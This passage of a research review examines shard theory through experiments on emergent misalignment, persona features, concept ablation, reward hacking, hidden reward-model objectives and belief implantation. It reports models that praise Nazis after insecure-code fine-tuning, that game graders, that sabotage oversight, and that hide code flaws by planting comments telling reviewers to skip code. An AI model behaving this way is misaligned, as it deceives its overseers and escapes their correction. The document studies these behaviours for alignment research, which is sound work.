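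| Maze network | Yes, 11 channels track the cheese | Yes, in part: edits redirect the mouse | Not tested |
| Crafter critic | Probably, for diamonds about to be collected | Not tested in the actor | Followed during training only |
| Gradient routing | The trainer assigns a module to it | Yes: the diamond module alone steers to diamonds | Not tested |

The entries in the second column meet a looser standard than the one in the first section. None of these agents had to keep track of a hidden object, so the experiments provide little evidence about latent variables.

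The maze network is the best support for the claim about choice, because the group changed the representation and saw the route change. The network would also be convenient for testing the last claim. Someone could train it further, perhaps on mazes with new objects, and then edit channel 55 again to see whether the mouse still follows it.

Naderi and colleagues came nearest to this when they repeated their ranking tests on versions of the agent saved at different points in training. The critic's rankings improved as the agent got better at collecting each item. But the game rewarded the agent for diamonds throughout, so these tests can't show how the agent would behave once the reward stopped.

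## Experiments on language models: what training attaches to

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Its developers then train it towards particular behaviour, by fine-tuning it on examples of the answers they want or by rewarding its better answers. This order of training makes language models closer to Turner's diamond robot than the game-playing agents were, so they are a better test of his claim that later training attaches behaviour to concepts already in the network. Experiments on them can also show which concepts those are.

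### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw the user hadn't asked for. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

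How often models give misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues' original study found misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6 per cent of the time on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the original study, reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The second comparison matters more here because the model still learned to write insecure code, but the answers implied a different sort of author, one who supplies a flawed example on request rather than hiding a flaw from a person who trusts them.

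Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, express this idea as a formula. They treat a model as a mixture of personas, the characters in whose voice it might write. The probability of answer y to prompt x is then

P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x),

where the sum is over personas p. Suppose there are only two, an honest assistant with a weight of 0.99 and a saboteur with a weight of 0.01. Asked for ordinary code, the assistant would include a hidden flaw 1 per cent of the time and the saboteur 50 per cent of the time. If training worked like Bayesian updating, one flawed answer would raise the saboteur's weight to about 0.34, and a second would raise it to about 0.96. If the user had asked for flawed code to show a class, both personas would supply it equally readily, and the weights wouldn't move.

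Fine-tuning isn't Bayesian updating, and no model changes this much after two examples. But the formula shows how training on code could affect answers about history, since every answer depends on the weight given to the saboteur.

### Persona features

If this account is right, researchers should be able to find a representation of the saboteur inside the network. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance or any of several other subjects made it broadly misaligned, just as fine-tuning on insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

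The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a list of 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activity. They derived the features from GPT-4o's activity on part of its original training text. They then found the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and tested each by adding its direction to the original model's activity. Ten of them strongly affected misalignment.

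The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts meant to get around a model's rules through role-play. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave much better. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

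This is strong evidence that the features influence behaviour. It is slightly weaker evidence that fine-tuning works through old concepts, because the autoencoder's features were fixed before fine-tuning began. If fine-tuning had built a new concept, the autoencoder could have represented it only as a combination of old ones. But the old features were enough to produce the misbehaviour in a model that had never seen the bad advice, so the misbehaviour did not require a new concept.

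Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Adding a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They searched a million web documents for text that the features reflect, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The models had apparently learned what a villain is from fiction and other writing, well before fine-tuning.

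Most of these experiments use imitation, while shard theory is about reward. Wang and colleagues also tested reward by training o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers on one subject. The reward was a single number and contained no description of a villain, yet the model became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning it sometimes referred to personas such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". Its behaviour had come to depend partly on a kind of character, as one would expect if reward strengthens whichever existing concepts help to produce the rewarded answer.

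### Why the broad lesson comes more easily

A model could also fit the training data by learning to give bad medical advice but behave well otherwise. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner (not the Alex Turner of shard theory) and colleagues studied why models usually misbehave more broadly instead. They first made the effect easier to study by training small models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Wang and colleagues report that models with only 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time and coherent answers 99 per cent of the time.

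Soligo and colleagues later compared the narrow solution with the broad one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise the result as showing that the broad solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Efficiency is roughly how much a weight change of a given size reduces the model's error on the training data.

The small diamond network suggests why an existing general concept would have this advantage, since more active features gain more weight there. Suppose a "bad adviser" feature has an activation of 1 during training, while a newly forming feature for "bad adviser, but only about medicine" has an activation of 0.2. The first gains five times as much weight. A feature's influence is its weight times its activation, so the first then contributes 25 times as much to the next answer. The training data includes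 no good advice on other subjects, so there are no contrast cases to correct this.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reach the narrow solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved substantially better. This fits Soligo's result, although the learning rate is only one of many things a trainer could vary.

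Contrast cases seem to help more. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five ways to keep narrow training from making a model broadly misaligned. The best overall was to mix in ordinary examples, selected for the largest gap between how well an aligned model and a misaligned one predict them.

### Where the effect fails to appear

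Only some models generalise this way. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds for each. They compared how the models completed 240 unfinished sentences. Insecure code made only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three other models showed the effect with one seed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests eight open models and finds virtually no effect in one of the two newest, Qwen3.8-27B.

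The two consistent cases in Schreiber and Goldstein's study both have more than 200 billion weights, which suggests that the effect needs a large model. But Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in much smaller models by training them on bad advice, so the data must matter as well as the size.

The timing also fits poorly with the claim that the broad lesson is easier, since one would expect an easier lesson to appear first. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the insecure-code task before their misalignment became detectable. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level after 8 of 40 training steps. Possibly the persona grows stronger from the start but takes a while to affect what the model writes. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the amount of bad data. With only 5 per cent bad answers, the toxic persona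 feature was already more active, although the model's misalignment score was still zero.

Harmless data can produce the effect too. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, reports that models trained to have quirks such as odd preferences in art or a liking for toilet humour gave misaligned answers in 4.5 to 5.9 per cent of their coherent responses. These rates are comparable to some published results for insecure code. Zhang and colleagues found that training on even the highest-voted chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site caused some misalignment, though the most downvoted answers caused more.

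Training on good chemistry answers seems unlikely to strengthen a villain persona. It may instead weaken the assistant persona by partly overwriting the training that made the model helpful and safe. Vetter and colleagues' results are consistent with both effects, since bad data also suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. If the assistant persona is weakened, some behavior that seems to reflect a new value may instead result from the loss of an old one.

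There is also some doubt about how quickly models recover. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that insecure code had misaligned, and 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1 per cent. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an even faster recovery when they trained a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when they made the lengths similar. This doesn't refute the earlier result, which came from a different model and different data, but researchers who see a quick recovery should check that the model hasn't mainly responded to a change in style.

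### Villains only near the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account itself. They took 822 questions that people had put to chatbots and used the model's activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each question was from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, they had another model score how evil the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, meaning that questions closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get more evil answers.

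The form of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. The direction in a model's activity associated with misalignment also varied with the training data. Directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. But the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

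Li and colleagues also produced evil answers by instructing a model to be evil, and found that these answers didn't depend on distance. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to an evil persona. This is a good argument against a complete switch, and against the version of the formula in which the saboteur gains the same weight for every prompt. It is a weaker argument against shards, because they are supposed to be active only in some contexts.

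A defender of shard theory shouldn't take too much comfort from this. Behaviour that spreads to similar questions is what almost any theory of learning predicts, with or without a concept of a villain. What does bear on the theory is that Li and colleagues measured similarity in the original model's own representations. The way the model already organised its inputs predicted where the new behaviour would appear, and the researchers could have made the prediction before training. (They reported the layer of the network that worked best, but many others gave similar results.)

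In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that this dependence on context can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

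They saw the same thing with code. After training on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When they asked it to write its answer inside a template for a computer program, the rate rose to 22.3 per cent. Training a misaligned model on 10,000 helpful conversations afterwards didn't remove this tendency either. Even the model that had learned insecure code as teaching material, the control in the original study, misbehaved when the question mentioned an educational purpose. (The researchers showed this in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model.)

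The safe recipes served as contrast cases and separated the dishes with poison from those without. But the model learned more than "poison the fish". It also behaved badly in other ways whenever the sea came up, so the contrast cases limited when the character appeared without changing what it was like.

### Removing the concept during training

Steering shows that a concept can produce a behaviour, but doesn't show that training needed the concept in order to instil it. A method that Casademunt and colleagues published in 2025, concept ablation fine-tuning, comes closer to testing this. They find directions in a model's activity that appear to represent an unwanted concept, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation. A person has to judge what each direction represents. If d is such a direction, with length 1, and h is the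 activity at some layer, they replace h during training with

h − (h · d)d.

This removes whatever part of the activity lies along d. Once training is over, they leave the activity alone.

In the small juice network, this would be like holding the reward feature q at 0 throughout training. The network would still learn to turn round for juice, and when q later became active again, it would have no influence on the decision.

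Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare the published results with their method, GRASP, on a model with 32 billion weights trained to write insecure code. Before training, the model wrote vulnerable code on 39.9 per cent of the test tasks.

| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Vulnerable code on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
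| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

When the better version of concept ablation kept the model from using the persona, the model mostly learned to write insecure code without the broad misbehaviour. The same data taught broad misbehaviour when the model could use the persona, which supports the claim that training attaches to whatever concepts are available.

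However, the model with the ablated concept also learned less of the task. It gained 44.9 percentage points over the untrained model, about 83 per cent of the 54-point gain from ordinary fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment tends to appear late, so the model might be better behaved partly because it had learned less.

GRASP makes this explanation less likely. It first trains the model normally and finds the dominant pattern in the change to the weights in each part of the network. It then discards that model and trains again from the start, subtracting the pattern from every update. The original concept stays in the network, but training can't easily make the model rely on it more. The resulting model had almost the full skill and gave no misaligned answers. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the pattern beforehand, so the evidence that the pattern represents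 a persona is mostly that misalignment disappears when it is removed.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used features they had tested first. They worked with an 8-billion-weight model and found 20 features that could both cause and reverse misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice, with a penalty for strengthening those features in the harmful direction. For a feature that goes up with misalignment, the penalty is

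λ · max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is its activity in the model being trained, z₀ is its activity in the original model, and λ sets how severe the penalty is. Misaligned answers fell from 40 per cent with no penalty to 2.8 per cent with the strongest one, although 12 per cent of the answers were then incoherent. Freezing the later layers avoided most of the incoherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice. Penalising randomly chosen features had little or no such effect, so the benefit didn't come merely from making learning harder.

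Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the 20 features by studying financial advice, but penalising them reduced misalignment by about 93 per cent on average across six subjects, including health, law and insecure code. This is hard to reconcile with Li's finding that the directions differ between datasets. However, the two groups used different models, and 20 features can cover more than a single direction can.

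When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, the misalignment gradually came back. Their tests suggest that the model had started using other features in the same part of the network that had a similar effect. Penalising these as well kept misalignment lower. So the first 20 features were the easiest way to produce the broad behaviour, but not the only one. Misalignment also returned when Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked a direction they had identified from labelled answers, rising from 0.6 per cent after one pass through the data to 3.3 per cent after two.

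Removing one concept changes what a model learns at first, but with continued training the model may learn to rely on a substitute that the trainer hasn't identified. This is discouraging for a trainer who hopes to choose what the model values.

### Whether training attaches to the grader

None of the concepts discussed so far was reward or the process that assigns it. Turner replied to Wentworth that the diamond robot wouldn't yet have a concept of the trainer's judgement when the rewards began. A language model may well have one by then, because it was pretrained on text about graders and tests.

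In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues taught a model 52 false claims about reward models, the networks that developers use to score answers during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) gives as examples the claims that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate, and lower scores to Kotlin programs that use a certain kind of variable. Marks and colleagues trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that they hadn't trained it to exploit.

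The second finding is the important one because a model that had only learned habits would put chocolate in recipes but would have no reason to act on a bias it had only been told about. This model's behaviour seems to depend on something like "what reward models prefer", so a new belief about reward models changes what it does. Pope and Turner describe the same kind of tie to a latent variable in the juice story, but here the latent variable is the grader's preferences.

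Marks and colleagues deliberately built such a model, so their result shows that the tie is possible but doesn't show that ordinary training produces it. They then trained the model to conceal its objective and challenged other researchers to find it. *Diff Mining* describes one way to do this, which is to compare a model's word predictions before and after fine-tuning. Words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" stood out, and so did "AI", which fits an objective about AI reward models in general.

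Models that learn from reward on coding tasks sometimes find ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported finding that learning to reward hack in its production training environments could make a model broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues report that further training on human feedback left some of the misalignment in place, but only in certain contexts.

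A model can learn reward hacking without wanting reward, just as the agent in Crafter learned to walk into lava. Each successful trick strengthens the thinking that produced it, whether or not that thinking involves a grader. A model that cheats may therefore behave like a robot that goes to the terminal without sharing its motive.

Inoculation prompting, one of the remedies, suggests that the model learns more than a desire for reward. The trainer tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model still hacks in the same ways for the same rewards, yet it becomes much less misaligned elsewhere. If training had only strengthened a desire for reward, permission shouldn't make much difference. The result makes sense if the model is also learning what sort of character cheats, because someone who cheats with permission isn't dishonest. The comparison has the same structure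 as the one between hidden flaws and flaws written for a class.

Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on other kinds of bad training data, using imitation rather than reward. Inoculation removed the misalignment on standard questions, but prompts that resembled the inoculating sentence brought some of it back, even when they had the opposite meaning. Less of the misalignment came back when the model learned from answers it had written itself, which is closer to how training with reward works.

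OpenAI's results on cheating were milder. When Wang and colleagues trained models to hack the rewards on real coding problems, they found no broad misalignment on their main test, but the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona feature was more active. This misbehaviour was more closely related to cheating than the misbehaviour in the insecure-code experiments was to code. Together, the two companies' findings suggest that the outcome depends on details of the training.

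Models also seem to have focused on graders outside such experiments. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents involved in an incident that July seemed to have acted mainly because they wanted to understand how a scorer worked.

### How strong an interest in reward becomes

Turner expected agents trained with reward to care somewhat about reward itself, but less than about the things they were rewarded for. None of these experiments compares the strength of the two interests. Marks's model put the grader's supposed tastes ahead of a good recipe, and a reward hacker passes the tests without solving the problem. On those tasks, both come close to what Turner calls a reward optimiser. But Marks and colleagues deliberately built the first model to behave this way, and the second may be following a set of learned tricks.

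A supporter of shard theory can point out that in nearly all of these results, the model already had the concepts that the training used. Features for villains came from stories, and blocking them changed what the model learned. Even the model that served the grader relied on beliefs about reward models that Marks and colleagues had given it first. Reward and fine-tuning seem to build on what a network already represents, as Turner predicted.

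A critic could accept these findings and argue that they undermine the hopeful part of the theory. Betley and colleagues trained their model on thousands of examples of insecure code, and it learned to act like a certain kind of person. The juice example suggests that an agent will come to value the object its rewards have in common, but a language model's answers also have an author in common, and often a grader. The model already has well-developed concepts of both, and they apply to every task it receives. A robot trained on a lot of text before it fetches its first diamond could come to value being the sort of robot that fetches diamonds, or satisfying whoever checks them.

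The critic's reading doesn't make reward special, however. A thought about the grader gains influence in the same way as a thought about juice, so whether it stays weak depends on how often models think about graders while earning rewards, and how much those thoughts help them. Researchers could test more directly what a model cares about by using existing belief-editing methods to change what it believes about its grader, without changing the task. A model that cares about the task should answer as before, while one that cares about the grader should change its answers to suit the new belief.

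## Experiments on networks whose concepts change

No published experiment appears to test directly whether a network keeps a value when the concept it depends on changes. Researchers have studied parts of this question separately, mostly in language models and usually for other reasons.

### What a direct test would involve

In one possible experiment, a network has a concept of jade but can't yet tell nephrite from jadeite. A researcher rewards it for picking jade from trays that also hold contrast cases, such as green glass. She then confirms that the concept drives the choice by swapping the network's internal activity between trays, as Mini and colleagues did between mazes.

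Next she stops all reward and trains the network only to predict facts that depend on which mineral a stone is, such as its density. Once a probe shows that the network represents two minerals where it used to represent one, she brings back the trays and repeats the swaps. As a control, she also trains a copy of the network for the same amount of time on predictions about an unrelated subject, because almost any further training can weaken a disposition.

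| Does the network still pick jade? | Which edits change its choice? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Edits to the old representation | The value stayed with the old concept |
| Yes | Edits to the new representations | The value moved to the new concepts |
| Yes | Neither | Another feature, such as greenness, took over |
| No, but the control copy does | | The value was lost when the concept changed |
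| No, and neither does the control copy | | Ordinary forgetting |

If the network still picks jade, the experimenter can offer it one piece of each mineral to see whether it now prefers one. With different prediction data, she could use the same design to study refinement, by teaching the network the crystal structure of jade, or elimination, by teaching it that a stone it used to look for was a hoax.

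If an agent has separate outputs for actions and predictions, prediction errors can change the layers that the two outputs share, but not the action output. A language model uses one output for both, so training on more text may overwrite the disposition itself, even if the concept stays the same.

### How long concepts last

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features through the training of two Pythia models, which have 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used a crosscoder, a tool that learns a single list of features for several networks at once. It approximates the activity a of snapshot θ on input x as

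a(x, θ) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ(θ) + b(θ),

where fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is, dᵢ(θ) is the feature's direction in that snapshot, and b(θ) is a constant. If a snapshot lacks a feature, the feature's direction there shrinks to almost nothing, so its length shows whether the feature is present.

The researchers compared 32 snapshots taken over 143,000 training steps. Most features began to form around step 1,000, and most lasted for more than 60 per cent of the snapshots. Only 21 snapshots come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed then and lasted this long was present for nearly all the remaining training.

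The features' directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most of them turned so sharply that they ended up nearly at right angles to where they had pointed before. After that they turned slowly, and the final directions still resembled the ones just after the sharp turn.

This matters for a shard whose influence on action depends on a fixed direction. In the earlier diamond example, if the feature's direction turns until its cosine similarity with the old one is 0.9, the input to the decision falls from 5 to 4.5, and the robot still approaches with a probability of about 0.99. A 90-degree turn would remove the shard's influence. These results are fairly encouraging for Turner's plan, which introduces reward only after pretraining, when the sharp turn is over.

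They cover refinement at most, however. The formula uses the same fᵢ(x) for every snapshot, so a feature can change its direction and strength but can't start responding to different inputs. If a concept of jade split in two, the crosscoder would probably show one feature fading and two others appearing. The persistence of most features is therefore weak evidence about what happens when concepts split. Ge and colleagues also didn't tie a disposition to any of the features.

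Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found something closer to merging. They compared snapshots of BLOOM, a multilingual model with a billion weights, after it had been trained on 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. For each feature, they estimated how much switching it off would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then calculated each snapshot's share of that feature's total effect.

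Early in training, BLOOM had separate features for different languages. One detected main verbs only in English, and 78 per cent of its total effect across the training snapshots was in the earliest one and 7 per cent in the last. Later the model relied more on features that worked across languages. Between 55 and 341 billion training tokens, its accuracy hardly changed, but the most important features for different languages overlapped considerably more, especially for languages with Latin script. The model kept more language-specific features for Hindi and Arabic.

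Here a behaviour survived while some of the features behind it were replaced. But prediction training kept correcting the model's verbs throughout, so the result only shows what happens when the equivalent of reward continues. The result is also a small problem for Turner's idea of "job security". Training reinforced the English verb feature whenever it helped, yet the feature still lost most of its influence, presumably because a more general one worked better. However, a grammatical habit isn't a value, and the researchers had to judge what each feature represented.

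### Before and after fine-tuning

Crosscoders can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Earlier comparisons had found features with no direction in the original model, which looked like new concepts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of them were not new. The usual method penalises long directions, so it can shrink a feature's direction to zero in the original model even though the concept is there. It can also represent the concept in that model using other features.

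The researchers tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. The usual method listed 3,176 features as belonging only to the chat model, but most failed checks for these two errors. When the researchers changed the method to keep only the most active features in each batch of text, most of the features it listed as chat-only passed. These included features for harmful requests and false statements by the user.

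The researchers then ranked the top 3,176 features from the improved method by how specific they were to the chat model. Adding the more specific half to the original model's activity closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions at the start of a reply, while adding the other half closed 6 per cent. So chat training seems to produce some features that matter for behaviour, although fewer than the usual method suggests.

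But Minder and colleagues can't tell a new concept from an old one that has started responding to different inputs, and researchers studying how values survive need to make this distinction. For example, the chat model's feature for harmful requests may be a narrower version of an older feature for danger, but nobody has checked whether dispositions that were tied to the old feature are now tied to the new one.

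### Moving a direction from one model to another

A steering direction tests the tie between a representation and behaviour more directly. If a direction found in one version of a model has the same effect in a later version, the tie has probably survived the training in between.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tried this with directions that improve performance in mathematics. It swapped them between the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, its instruction-following version and its mathematics version. Most swaps produced a worthwhile gain compared with the gain from directions trained for the recipient, so these directions seem to largely survive fine-tuning. As far as anyone knows, the fine-tuning only refined the concepts involved.

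*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) uses a similar measure for directions that make text more positive or negative. It divides the effect of the transferred direction by the effect of a new one found in the recipient, and excludes cases where the new direction has very little effect. The same ratio would suit the jade experiment. If the old jade direction scored low and a new one had a strong effect, that would suggest that the tie had moved.

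A direction can keep its effect without representing a concept, though. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), researchers steered two models on simple word tasks and then changed which label stood for which answer. Without steering, the models followed the new labels. But the effect of steering didn't reverse when the labels changed, and part of it stayed with the same literal label. So a direction that seems to mean "choose jade" might partly mean "write the word jade". If the word's use later changed, the direction could still affect the word but lose its connection with the stone.

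The same work shows why such tests need control directions. In a Llama model, the intended direction had an effect of 0.824, while none of the four control directions of the same size exceeded 0.085. In a Qwen model, the intended direction had an effect of 0.544, but three of the control directions had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665. A researcher who transferred only the intended direction in Qwen could easily mistake the effect of a general disturbance for evidence that the tie had survived.

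When two models encode things differently, a researcher can translate a direction instead of copying it. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) does this with a learned matrix A and vector p, which convert a small model's activity into that of a larger model in the same family. A direction v in the small model becomes Av + p in the large one. Like de Blanc's map between ontologies, this wouldn't settle what to do when a concept splits, because the formula turns one direction for jade into one direction in the large model.

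### Changing what a model believes

Synthetic document fine-tuning changes a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents that treat a claim as true. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) used about 40,000 documents, including articles and textbooks, to make Claude 3.5 Haiku believe, for example, that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The documents describe the world and contain no examples of how the model should behave.

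Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. For example, they asked a model that had learned a wrong baking temperature to write software for a smart oven. The models consistently acted on what they had learned, except when the claims were the most absurd ones. They mostly kept the belief when the researchers told them they had just learned something false, and when another model argued against it for four turns.

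So the models' choices changed along with their beliefs, but the jade experiment requires a change in a concept. Someone who learns a new baking temperature still means the same thing by "cake". The model was presumably trying to write useful oven software throughout, and changed only its view of how to do so. This is what we would expect if its behaviour depends on a world model, as shard theory says, but it doesn't show what would happen if the concept of a cake changed.

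The false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law comes closer to changing a concept, but the method worked less well for it. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, yet identified the error when researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law. A belief can therefore guide some choices and not others, so an experimenter who changes a concept has to check that the change holds in the situations she tests.

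Wang and colleagues also looked at how a new belief affects the pursuit of a goal. They instructed a model to hide security flaws in code, and trained it to believe that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. The model sometimes added such comments. When they showed it both the true and the false account of what reviewers do, it could tell that the implanted one was false, yet it had used that belief anyway. The goal stayed the same while the means changed, but the goal came from the instructions, so the experiment didn't test a learned value. (Putting the false claim in the instructions as well had the same effect.)

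The model that Marks and colleagues trained to please reward models had a learned goal and acted on false claims about those models, but it had learned the claims before the goal. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used the same order, training models on documents about the models' intended values and then fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents used earlier. This supports the view that existing concepts help to determine which value forms. To learn whether the value lasts when concepts change, researchers would have to give the models the new documents after the fine-tuning.

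They would also have to write those documents carefully. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but included no examples of it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Reward hacking rose or fell depending on what the documents said. Describing a behavior can therefore change a model's disposition toward it, so documents meant to change a model's concept of jade should describe the stones and never mention what a model does with them.

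An invented gemstone would suit a language model better than real jade, since the model has probably read that jade is two minerals. Slocum and colleagues found that their method works best when nothing in the model's earlier training contradicts the claim. In one test, probes trained to separate false claims from true ones failed on every false claim about events after the model's training data ended. A researcher could introduce the gemstone in one set of documents, train the model to choose it, and then describe the discovery that it is really two minerals in another set.

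### Splitting, elimination and goals kept in words

Nobody appears to have tested what happens to a learned disposition when the concept it depends on splits, or when the model learns that the thing the concept refers to never existed. The evidence on merging concepts comes from experiments on grammar, in which training was still correcting the behaviour. Refinement has the most evidence, but it is mainly about whether features and directions persist.

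*OPINE-World* (2026) is that year's closest work on goals under new concepts. It describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent writes its world model as a program and revises it as it learns. To test how well different kinds of program adapt, the researchers change how an existing object works, introduce new objects and relations, or change a rule of the whole game.

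The agent keeps its goal separately, as a description in ordinary language. When it sees a new reward or revises the description, it translates the description into conditions on the objects in its current model. This lets it restate the goal in terms of objects it didn't know about when it first wrote the description.

But the agent's goal is a written sentence that it can reread, whereas a shard's influence is part of the network's weights. The tests measure how easily the program adapts and don't compare what the agent pursues before and after its concepts change.
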